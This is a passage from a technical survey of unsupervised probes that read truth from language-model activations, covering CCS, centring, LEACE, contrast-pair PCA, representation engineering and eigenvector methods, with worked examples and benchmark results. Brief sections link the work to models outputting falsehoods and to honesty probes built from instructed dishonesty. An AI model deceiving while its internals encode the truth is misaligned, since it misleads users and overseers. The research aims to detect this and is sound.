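An example with two coordinates shows what this does. The first coordinate represents truth. It is $t$ for the Yes text and $-t$ for the No text, because one is true when the other is false. The second contains some feature $s$ that both texts share, such as their topic, plus 5 for the word "Yes" or minus 5 for "No". The Yes activation is then $(t, s+5)$ and the No activation $(-t, s-5)$. Four questions give:

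| $(t, s)$ | Yes | No | Yes, centred | No, centred | Difference of centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 6) | (−2, −4) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| (−2, 1) | (−2, 6) | (2, −4) | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) | (−4, 0) |
| (2, −1) | (2, 4) | (−2, −6) | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) | (4, 0) |
| (−2, −1) | (−2, 4) | (2, −6) | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) | (−4, 0) |

The averages are $(0, 5)$ and $(0, -5)$. Subtracting them removes the answer word, and taking the difference within each pair then removes $s$, leaving only truth. Without centring, the differences would be $(2t, 10)$, with a mean square of 16 in the truth coordinate and 100 in the other. A method that looked for the largest coordinate would choose the answer word, which is 10 in every pair and so gives no information about the answers.

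For pair differences, the two subtractions amount to one. With $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ and average difference $\bar d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$,

$$\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^- = (h_i^+ - h_i^-) - (\mu^+ - \mu^-) = d_i - \bar d.$$

Standard PCA subtracts the average, so running it on the differences gives the same direction with or without this normalisation. The step is essential for CCS because CCS scores each text separately.

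The averages should be computed separately for each prompt template. Suppose a second template gives the answer word a strength of 1 instead of 5, so the raw differences in the second coordinate are 10 for the first template and 2 for the second. If both templates are equally common, the overall average is 6, and subtracting it leaves 4 and −4. These values have a mean square of 16, as large as that of truth, but they only show which template a pair came from. Subtracting each template's own average leaves zero for both. Burns and colleagues therefore normalised each template separately, and they recomputed the averages on each new dataset before applying a direction to it. This requires a batch of texts from the new dataset but no labels. Cluster normalisation, a later refinement, does the same within groups of similar activations.

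Burns and colleagues also rescaled each group's activations using the average length of its vectors, a step they consider less essential. If the two groups were scaled by very different factors, shared features would no longer cancel. In the example, halving only the No activations would change the differences to $(1.5t, 0.5s)$, which depend on $s$ again.

The subtraction can also remove information about truth. If the answer to every question were yes, $t$ would always be 2, and centring would reduce the truth coordinate to zero. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced datasets of proposed solutions to school maths problems. When every training solution was correct, CCS and contrast-pair PCA did significantly worse than on balanced data, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did as well or better, which is hard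 to explain. Perhaps some wrong solutions are much more obviously wrong than others, so $t$ still varies after centring.

### Erasing the answer word

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can distinguish two groups of activations with a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the groups have different averages. The theorem covers convex losses, including the usual one for training probes. After centring, both averages are zero, so a linear probe on a single activation can no longer tell "Yes" from "No" with a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

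LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a stronger treatment, because it deletes the relevant direction instead of shifting the groups along it. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the component along which the rescaled averages differ, and undoes the rescaling:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \bar h).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of all activations, $W$ rescales, $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and $P$ projects onto the direction that LEACE deletes. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE turns the Yes activation into $(t, 0)$ and the No activation into $(-t, 0)$. Centring keeps $s$, but LEACE deletes it along with the answer word because they share a coordinate. Both methods give pair differences of $(2t, 0)$. In a real model, the deleted direction could also contain some information about truth.

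When the answer in each text is known, as it always is here, centring distorts the activations less than LEACE does. In a post on this case, EleutherAI shows that the smallest change that equalises the two groups' averages is to shift each group by a constant. Separate centring does the same but also removes the overall average. EleutherAI also warns that shifting the groups differently can make nonlinear traces of the answer word easier to extract, which matters mainly for nonlinear probes. LEACE cannot add information in this way because it applies the same formula to every activation.

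Mallen and colleagues used LEACE before fitting both CCS and contrast-pair PCA. In later work on a method called VINC-S, EleutherAI used LEACE to erase information about which answer a text contained and which paraphrase of the statement it used.

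## Fitting a probe by logical consistency

After the activations are centred, CCS looks for weights that separate true texts from false ones without using labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one text in each pair is true. Burns and colleagues express this constraint as a loss, a number that is low when a probe's outputs satisfy the constraint, and adjust the probe to minimise the loss.

### The loss

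The probe is linear, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde h(x) + b)$, where $\tilde h(x)$ is the centred activation of text $x$. It gives each question two probabilities, $p(x^+)$ that the Yes text is true and $p(x^-)$ that the No text is true. The consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2,$$

which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also achieves this, however, and it says nothing about any question. The confidence loss therefore penalises indecision:

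$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

CCS minimises the sum of the two, averaged over all contrast pairs. Some examples:

| $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pair (0.9, 0.2) is almost consistent and clearly favours "Yes", so its loss is low. At (0.5, 0.5) the probe is perfectly consistent but uninformative, and only the confidence term penalises it. At (0.9, 0.9) the probe rates both texts as likely true, which is inconsistent, and both terms penalise it. The last row shows why the confidence term is not enough by itself, since a probe that labels every text false has no confidence loss.

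The confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. If a probe outputs the same number $k$ for every text, its total loss is $(2k-1)^2 + k^2$, which is lowest at $k = 0.4$ instead of 0.5. There is no good reason for this bias towards "false". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) corrects it by squaring the smallest of four numbers, $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. Constant outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 then have the same loss.

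To fit the probe, Burns and colleagues:

1. start from a random $\theta$ of length one;
2. adjust $\theta$ and $b$ with AdamW, a standard optimiser, for 1,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01;
3. repeat this ten times from different starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

The restarts are needed because the optimiser only moves downhill from wherever it begins, and it can get stuck in a poor solution.

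For a new question, $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They usually differ a little, so CCS averages them:

$$\hat p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right].$$

For (0.9, 0.2) this gives 0.85. The loss is the same for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so deciding whether a high value means "Yes" or "No" requires more information.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) points out that the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+) > p(x^-)$, or equivalently when $\theta \cdot (\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-) > 0$. The constant $b$ therefore has no effect on the answer. CCS only compares the two texts of a pair, rather than classifying each one as true or false, so both can fall on the same side of 0.5. For example, if a probe outputs 0.9 for $x^+$ and 0.8 for $x^-$, it rates both texts as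 true, but the average is 0.55 and CCS answers "Yes". When Fry and colleagues plotted one model's activations, the probe's 0.5 boundary did not cleanly separate the true texts from the false ones.

### Results on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, topic classification of news and encyclopedia text, natural language inference, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA), balanced the answers, trained on 60% and tested on the rest. The models are now old and small, but researchers still use the method. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* builds new measures on it, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes it among its unsupervised baselines.

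The main comparison was with zero-shot answers, which means asking the model directly, without worked examples, and taking whichever answer it considers more probable. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question. Burns and colleagues corrected for this by shifting the threshold until each answer came up half the time, and this calibration raised the average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot easily answer questions zero-shot, so they first trained both to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracies in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts, were:

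| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's zero-shot accuracy was 90.5%, well above CCS's 77.6%.

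CCS, an unsupervised probe, beat the models' own zero-shot answers by an average of four points. Without T5, whose zero-shot answers were not much better than guessing, the gap shrinks to less than two points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than zero-shot. Burns and colleagues put the standard error at no more than 0.8 percentage points, based on 3,800 test questions, so the average gap is very unlikely to be noise from the choice of questions. But the results vary so much across only five models that the average is a weak guide to how CCS would do on a sixth. CCS also fell 12.5 points short of the ceiling, about three times its gain over zero-shot.

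CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording than calibrated zero-shot, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 points across prompts compared with 6.1. It also transferred between datasets, averaging 71.8% across them when trained only on Amazon reviews, slightly more than the 71.2% it reached when trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues suggest that right and wrong answers differ more clearly on easy tasks such as sentiment, which makes the direction easier to find. Transfer rules out the explanation that each probe had learnt which answer is more common in its dataset. But the probes could still be detecting some other feature that correlates with the right answer in all ten datasets, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that features other than truth can have an equally low loss.

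CCS needed surprisingly little data and sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although this varied a lot between datasets. Burns and colleagues conclude that the direction is relatively easy to find. The averages for centring must have come from a larger batch, because centring one pair on itself leaves only zeros. They also used the prompt with the best zero-shot accuracy for this test, and finding that prompt requires labels.

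Fry and colleagues found that untrained random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy over five datasets, and reached 80.7% on film reviews with DeBERTa. This is partly because the scoring takes the better of each probe's two orientations, but on 400 test questions that would raise pure guessing only to about 52%. Many directions evidently carry some information about the answers to easy questions, so a random probe is a fairer baseline for CCS than 50%.

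Two results count against the idea that CCS merely recovers what the model was going to say. If it did, CCS should have worked better on the last layer of T5 and UnifiedQA than on their middle layers, and it did not. The second result comes from a version of DeBERTa without the extra training, tested with the answer word in the middle of the prompt. Reading answers from the model's output at the last token gave only 71.6%, compared with 93.7% for CCS. This is good evidence that CCS can extract more than can be read from the output at that position, though only for one model and one easy dataset.

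### Misleading prefixes

Latent knowledge matters most when a model outputs something false. To create this situation, Burns and colleagues used their prefix of seven questions with absurd answers, one of which places the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped that the model would imitate the false answers and get the real question wrong, even if its activations encoded the correct answer.

The prefix had little effect on most models. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. DeBERTa showed a smaller effect in the opposite direction, with CCS losing 3.1 points and zero-shot only 0.8. The UnifiedQA result also holds only for the encoder.

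Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so they concede that the misleading prefix may lower accuracy because it is unlike the text the model normally sees. If correct and incorrect answers lower accuracy equally, the cause isn't imitation of false answers. They point out in defence that the prefix changed UnifiedQA's most probable words. For film reviews, these had been "positive" and "negative", but after the prefix many of them were numbers, like some of the answers in it. This looks like imitation of the prefix's format rather than its falsehood, since a number is not a false verdict on a film.

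The experiment shows that CCS can stay accurate when a model's output gets worse, but not that a model can represent the truth while outputting the opposite. Burns and colleagues did not test deliberate deception, because they knew of no existing setup for it.

### Why the confidence term matters more

CCS originally included the confidence term to prevent the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem tested whether the term does more than that, using the middle layer of Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS works well. They removed one term at a time and trained each version from 30 random starting points. Full CCS averaged between 87% and 100%, depending on the dataset. The averages were between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term.

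A probe can output 0.5 everywhere if its weights shrink to zero or if it points in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Schouten and Bloem prevented both by fixing the length of $\theta$ and removing all directions without variation. If the confidence term's only function were to prevent this useless solution, the consistency term should then have worked alone, but it averaged only 58% to 74%.

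The trouble is that directions with very little variation remain. Suppose a probe that points in one of them gives the two texts of a pair scores of 0.02 and 0.01, while a probe that points along truth gives them 2 and −1.5:

| Direction | $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little variation | 0.505, 0.502 | 0.0001 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Truth | 0.881, 0.182 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.037 |

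The uninformative direction does better on consistency alone, because two probabilities close to 0.5 always add up to nearly one. The confidence term reverses the order, because probabilities near 0 or 1 require scores far from zero. When $\theta$ has a fixed length, it has to point in a direction along which the activations vary a lot to produce such scores. On film reviews, probes fitted with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, while probes fitted with the consistency term alone had almost no component along the first few principal components.

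Schouten and Bloem conclude that the aim should be relative consistency, meaning that the sum of the two scores should be small relative to their magnitudes. The confidence term is a rough way of achieving this, but it also pulls the probe towards high-variance directions, even when truth is not one of them. In an online comment, Burns agreed that the confidence loss "doesn't seem like quite what we want" and described CCS as more of a prototype than a practical tool.

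Other work also casts doubt on the consistency term. EleutherAI tried to improve on contrast-pair PCA with a method that weights variance and negation consistency separately. On average over all layers, the variance term helped slightly and the consistency term hurt slightly. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) uses no consistency loss. Its probe ends in a softmax layer, which forces the probabilities to add up to one. Every direction is therefore consistent, so consistency can't help choose between them.

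### How much the starting point matters

Schouten and Bloem's 30 starting points also show how reliable CCS is. On some datasets every run ended with almost the same accuracy. On others the result was largely a matter of luck:

| Dataset | Lowest (%) | Median (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDB film reviews | 86 | 87 | 88 |
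| SNLI (inference between sentences) | 49 | 86 | 90 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 51 | 55 | 68 |
| RTE (inference between sentences) | 46 | 50 | 61 |

SNLI is the most worrying case. Every run uses the same activations and loss, but one starting point leads to 90% accuracy and another to chance-level accuracy. On COPA and RTE, even the best run is mediocre.

Keeping the best of several restarts helps only if probes with a low loss tend to be accurate. Confident outputs help lower the loss, but Fry and colleagues found that they don't always go with high accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, the probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more confident outputs than the probe on its decoder, but the encoder probe's accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop interpreting CCS outputs as probabilities.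 Their result also suggests that choosing between encoder and decoder by their losses, as Burns and colleagues did, could select the less accurate probe.

### The midpoint-displacement loss

Fry and colleagues tried to describe what CCS optimises without the sigmoid. For a unit vector $\theta$, they measure how far apart the two texts of a pair are and how far their midpoint is from zero:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\theta \cdot (\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-)\right)^2, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\theta \cdot (\tilde h_i^+ + \tilde h_i^-)\right)^2.$$

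A good direction should have a large $D$ and a small $M$. Midpoints matter because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. Scores of 1 and −1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, but scores of 6 and 4, which are just as far apart, become 0.998 and 0.982. The midpoint-displacement loss trades the two quantities off directly:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = \lambda M - (1 - \lambda) D, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

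When $\lambda$ was chosen to match CCS as closely as possible, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the CCS directions. This is a good match, since CCS directions from different starting points had a similarity of only 0.78 with each other. The best-matching $\lambda$ was always at least 0.9, which puts nearly all the weight on small midpoints.

With a different $\lambda$, chosen for accuracy, the new loss averaged 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. Fry and colleagues used labels to choose this $\lambda$, so the comparison is not quite fair. Most of the gain also came from a few cases where CCS failed. On news topics with DeBERTa, for example, CCS got 50.0% and the new loss 82.5%. The best $\lambda$ there was zero, which leaves only the displacement and makes the method almost the same as contrast-pair PCA. But ignoring midpoints can also lower accuracy. On Amazon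 reviews with UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS got 94.0% and PCA 76.8%. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS owes its success more to the contrast pairs than to any particular loss.

### Autoregressive models

CCS had its weakest results on autoregressive models, which process text from left to right and predict the next token, as today's chatbots do. On GPT-J it reached 61.7%, against a ceiling of 78.1%. In Fry and colleagues' experiments it did worse still on GPT-Neo, where its 55.1% was no better than the 56.0% from random probes. Supervised probes reached 75.8% on GPT-Neo, so the activations did contain the answers.

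Errors in the code may explain some of this. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list, the code wrongly added a space and an end-of-text marker after the answer when it prepared text for GPT-J. Since CCS reads the last token, it would have read the marker instead of the answer. Whether this affected the published figures is unclear.

In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) investigated the causes and improved CCS on autoregressive models by replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. They also studied the effect of putting several worked examples before the question, and added "early exit" baselines, which turn the activations of an earlier layer directly into an answer. These baselines matter because CCS is hard to justify if stopping the model early works as well.

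Schouten and Bloem's results show that CCS can work well on an autoregressive model. With Llama-2-7b, it reached 94% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 59.5% for GPT-Neo. The gap may be due to the model, since Llama-2-7b is newer, or to the layer, since Schouten and Bloem used its middle layer while Fry and colleagues used GPT-Neo's last. No experiment here separates these two explanations.

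### From yes-no questions to rankings

A model's latent knowledge may also include comparisons, such as which countries are larger than others. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapts CCS to rankings. The simplest way is to pair a question such as "Is Canada larger than China?" with each answer, yes and no, and use the CCS loss unchanged. Eight countries give 28 such questions, enough to train a probe on a single ranking task, but the number of texts grows with the square of the number of items.

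Their cheaper alternative uses one text per item, such as "The size of Canada is", followed by a blank. The probe gives each item a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss for two items $A$ and $B$ is

$$\min\{\max(0,\, s_A - s_B + m),\ \max(0,\, s_B - s_A + m)\},$$

where $m$ is a margin. With $m = 0.2$, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 have a loss of 0.1, while 0.9 and 0.6 have none because they are far enough apart. The loss doesn't depend on which item comes out on top. A second version takes three items and requires one of them to be clearly closer to one of the other two. A third considers the whole list at once and pushes each item towards a rank of its own.

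These losses are a weaker test than negation. Numbers always have a consistent order, so any feature that spreads the items out will satisfy the margin loss. If the probe finds size rather than, for example, distance from Europe, this is probably because the question in the prompt is about size, which makes size prominent in the activations.

Stoehr and colleagues compared the probes with prompting on six datasets, ranging from country sizes to product reviews. For DeBERTa and GPT-2, each with little more than 100 million parameters, the probes generally did better than prompting, and those trained with the three-item loss did best. The gap was much narrower for MPT-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The evaluation reverses a ranking whenever the reverse fits better, which inflates the absolute accuracies. Even a random order of four items gets 69% of its pairs right on average. Stoehr and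 colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they trained the probes on some rankings and applied them to others. The probes did not do much worse than supervised ones, and transfer worked best between similar tasks, such as ordering different sets of adjectives by intensity.

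## Finding the direction by principal components and eigenvectors

CCS finds its direction by repeated small adjustments, and on some datasets the result depends heavily on the starting point. The methods below mostly avoid this by computing the direction as an eigenvector. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Software can find eigenvectors directly, so the same activations give the same direction every time, apart from its sign.

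### Contrast-pair PCA

Burns and colleagues tested this simpler approach alongside CCS. After centring the activations, they subtracted each question's No activation $\tilde h^-$ from its Yes activation $\tilde h^+$ and ran PCA on the differences. If $v$ is the first component, the sign of $v \cdot (\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-)$ gives the answer, once someone has decided which sign means "Yes". If the pairs are well made, the differences should mostly reflect which answer is true.

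This is nearly the same calculation as the one used to find the gender direction, except that centring would have removed gender. The truth direction remains after centring because "Yes" is the correct answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

One objection to PCA is that variance is not a fixed property of a feature. A network would behave the same if one layer doubled the scale of a direction and the next layer halved it again, but PCA would now rank that direction higher. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried a bimodal search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clumps, whatever their scale. With $z_i = \theta \cdot (\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-)$, it minimises

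$$L(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z \mid z < 0) + \mathrm{Var}(z \mid z \ge 0)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

The loss is 0 for two tight clumps of scores at −4 and 4, 0.5 for scores spread evenly around zero, and about 0.73 for scores that follow a bell curve. Like CCS, this search needs an optimiser and random restarts.

The three methods had similar accuracies, in per cent:

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of these five | T0 |
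|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| Bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |

Burns and colleagues also report a second set of figures for the same setting, with mean accuracies of 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for the bimodal search, so quoted results differ by up to one percentage point. In both sets, the two methods reach at least 97% of the accuracy of CCS.

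If three different ways of fitting a direction work about equally well, the accuracy probably comes mostly from the contrast pairs and rather little from the consistency loss. Fry and colleagues' results support this, since random probes reached 63.9% accuracy on contrast pairs without any fitting. PCA was also fairly robust to the misleading prefix, which lowered its accuracy on UnifiedQA by 2.1 points, compared with 9.5 points for the model's own calibrated answers.

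T0 is an exception, with PCA doing 12 points worse than CCS, or 19 by the second set of figures. T0 was trained on the test datasets, which is a good reason to exclude it when comparing CCS with zero-shot answers, but a weaker one when comparing two methods that use the same activations. The pairs make truth easy to find in most of these models, but the choice of method can still matter a lot.

### Confidence and consistency inside the variance

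It is less of a coincidence than it seems that PCA and CCS give similar results. EleutherAI shows that PCA on pair differences contains both of the ideas behind the CCS loss. Let $A$ and $B$ be the scores of the Yes text and the No text along some direction. Both average zero after centring, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = E[(A-B)^2] = \underbrace{E[A^2]}_{\mathrm{Var}(A)} + \underbrace{E[B^2]}_{\mathrm{Var}(B)} - 2\,\underbrace{E[AB]}_{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,B)}.$$

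The two variances are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The covariance is negative when a high score for one text goes with a low score for the other, which corresponds to consistency. PCA finds the direction that maximizes the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance.

The earlier example data show how this can go wrong. After centring, the truth coordinate was 2 or −2, with opposite signs in the two texts, and the shared coordinate was 1 or −1, with the same sign in both. Suppose the activations also have a third coordinate that varies independently in the two texts, with a variance of 25 in each:

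| Coordinate | Var(A) + Var(B) | −2 Cov(A, B) | Var(A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Shared | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Independent | 50 | 0 | 50 |

PCA picks the third coordinate, which carries no information about the answers. Its scores are not consistent at all, but they are large enough to give it the highest total. The bimodal search would avoid this mistake if the third coordinate followed a bell curve, because that coordinate would then have a loss of 0.73, compared with 0 for truth.

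### Representation engineering and looser pairs

*Representation Engineering* (2023) turned PCA on differences into a general method for reading concepts from activations, including truthfulness, morality and emotion. To read a concept, the method works as follows:

1. Put each text into a template that asks about the concept. For truthfulness, the template ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
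2. Record the activation at the last token, or at the word naming the concept for models like DeBERTa.
3. Pair the texts at random, subtract within each pair and normalise the differences.
4. Run PCA, take the first component as the "reading vector", and use labels to choose its sign.

Typically, between 5 and 128 pairs are enough.

Unlike a contrast pair, which gives one question two opposite answers, a random pair contains two different questions whose answers may both be true, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's doesn't cancel the topic. The scores of two unrelated texts have zero covariance, so the variance of their difference is twice the variance of a single text's score. Apart from the normalisation, PCA on many random pairs is therefore the same as PCA on the activations. In the example, truth would get a variance of 8 and the shared coordinate 2, instead of the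 16 and 0 from contrast pairs.

So it must be the template that makes the concept prominent. This is supported by an experiment on how pleasant people would find a scenario, in which accuracy fell greatly when the model read the scenarios without the template. *Representation Engineering* also reports that PCA on differences can do better when the texts in each pair are similar except for the concept.

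For behaviours such as honesty, the method uses more closely matched pairs. The model processes the same text twice, instructed once to pretend to be an honest person and once to pretend to be a dishonest one. Every difference runs from dishonest to honest, so centring the differences would remove what they have in common. To prevent this, the method reverses every second difference. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reverses differences at random for the same kind of calculation.

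Skipping the centring also works. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* proves that the result then doesn't depend on the order within pairs, because PCA uses only $\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$, and replacing $d_i$ with $-d_i$ leaves this sum unchanged. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) carelessly describes PCA as centring the differences between positive and negative examples, which would remove their average if every pair were subtracted in the same order.

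On six datasets with DeBERTa, the reading vectors averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 69% for CCS. The largest gap was on COPA, where the reading vectors scored 90% and CCS scored 61%. These results don't show that PCA is a better way of fitting a direction than CCS, because the prompts and tokens also differed. The reading vectors used a template written for each task and came from the token naming the concept, while the CCS results, taken from Burns and colleagues, used other prompts and the last token. When Burns and colleagues ran PCA with the same prompts and tokens as CCS, it showed no such advantage.

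The method can also be unstable when it uses few texts. In experiments on larger models, a small fraction of runs did much worse than average, which *Representation Engineering* attributes to samples that happened to vary in some superficial feature. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting many different concepts in text, the method beat random guessing but did significantly worse than difference in means and supervised probes. Its performance also fell substantially on unbalanced data.

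### VINC-S

EleutherAI used the decomposition to build a more flexible method, giving each part of the variance its own weight and adding two more terms. VINC-S stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It uses several paraphrases of every statement and of its negation. If $\bar X^+$ and $\bar X^-$ contain the activations of the statements and the negations, averaged over paraphrases, a direction $w$ gets a higher value for:

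- **Variance**, $w^\top[\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^+) + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^-)]w$, so that scores differ widely between statements.
- **Paraphrase invariance**, which is minus the average variance of the scores among paraphrases of the same statement.
- **Negation consistency**, $-w^\top[\mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^+, \bar X^-) + \mathrm{Cov}(\bar X^-, \bar X^+)]w$, so that a statement and its negation get opposite scores.
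- **Supervision**, which is the variance between the average activation of labelled true statements and that of labelled false ones. This term is optional.

Each term has the form $w^\top A w$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix, so their weighted sum does too:

$$A = \alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}.$$

The task is to maximise $w^\top A w$ among vectors of length one. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the length, the derivative of $w^\top A w - \lambda(w^\top w - 1)$ is zero when

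$$A w = \lambda w,$$

so every candidate is an eigenvector. Its value is $w^\top A w = \lambda$, so the best one has the highest eigenvalue. This has to be the most positive eigenvalue, because $A$ can also have negative ones of greater magnitude.

VINC-S includes two familiar methods as special cases. It becomes contrast-pair PCA when variance and negation consistency have equal weights and the other terms have zero weight. With supervision alone, it gives the difference in means, the direction from the average false activation to the average true one.

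EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, which make errors in Bob's prompts but not in Alice's. The team fitted directions on easy questions in Alice's prompts and measured AUROC on harder questions in Bob's. The averages over all layers were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | 0.63 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | 0.611 |

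EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful". After a search over many combinations of weights, the best settings gained less than 0.04 over PCA, and some of that gain probably comes from choosing the best settings after seeing the scores. All of them used variance and gave negation consistency no weight. This surprised the team, who had suspected that variance would be useless because they saw no principled reason to include it. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. At the earliest informative layer, all the settings that included variance performed about equally well.

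How the scores were used affected performance more than the weights did. Taking the difference between the two scores in a pair and averaging it over paraphrases had a large effect, and taking the difference was often necessary for good performance. This is further evidence that the contrast pairs matter more than the formula used to fit the direction.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem attack the weakness in the three-coordinate example directly. To measure consistency relative to the size of the scores, they compare the variance of the pair differences with the variance that the two texts have separately. Their difference form subtracts the second from the first, which leaves only $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$. If $X^+$ and $X^-$ are matrices whose rows are the centred activations, the best direction is the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue in

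$$-\left(X^{+\top} X^- + X^{-\top} X^+\right) w = \mu w.$$

In the example, the eigenvalues divided by the number of pairs are 8 for truth, 0 for the independent coordinate and −2 for the shared coordinate. The difference form therefore selects truth, whereas PCA selected the independent coordinate.

Geometrically, the same direction defines the mirror that best reflects each No activation onto its Yes activation. The squared distance between $x^+$ and the reflection of $x^-$ is $\lVert x^+ - x^- \rVert^2 + 4(w \cdot x^+)(w \cdot x^-)$. The first term doesn't depend on $w$, so the best mirror makes the average product of the two scores as negative as possible.

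The ratio form divides instead of subtracting:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A - B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}.$$

The ratio ranges from 0, when the two scores are always equal, to 2, when they are always opposite. It is $16/8 = 2$ for truth, $50/50 = 1$ for the independent coordinate and 0 for the shared coordinate. Because this form ignores scale, it can find a truth feature with little variance, but it can also find noise. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, many directions usually reach the maximum of 2 on the training data by chance.

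Schouten and Bloem compared these methods on nine datasets, using the middle layer of Llama-2-7b. At the answer token, PCA and both eigenproblems were within a point of the median CCS run on the five datasets where CCS was reliable. At the full stop after the answer, PCA failed on three datasets:

| Dataset | PCA (%) | CCS median (%) | Difference form (%) | Ratio form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
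| Cities and their countries | 51 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

PCA did find truth on these datasets, but in a lower-ranked component. The fourth component got 94% on the comparisons, and the second got 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews. Some unrelated feature must vary more between the two full stops than truth does. A rogue dimension is a plausible candidate, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions were strongly correlated with punctuation, but Schouten and Bloem did not identify the feature.

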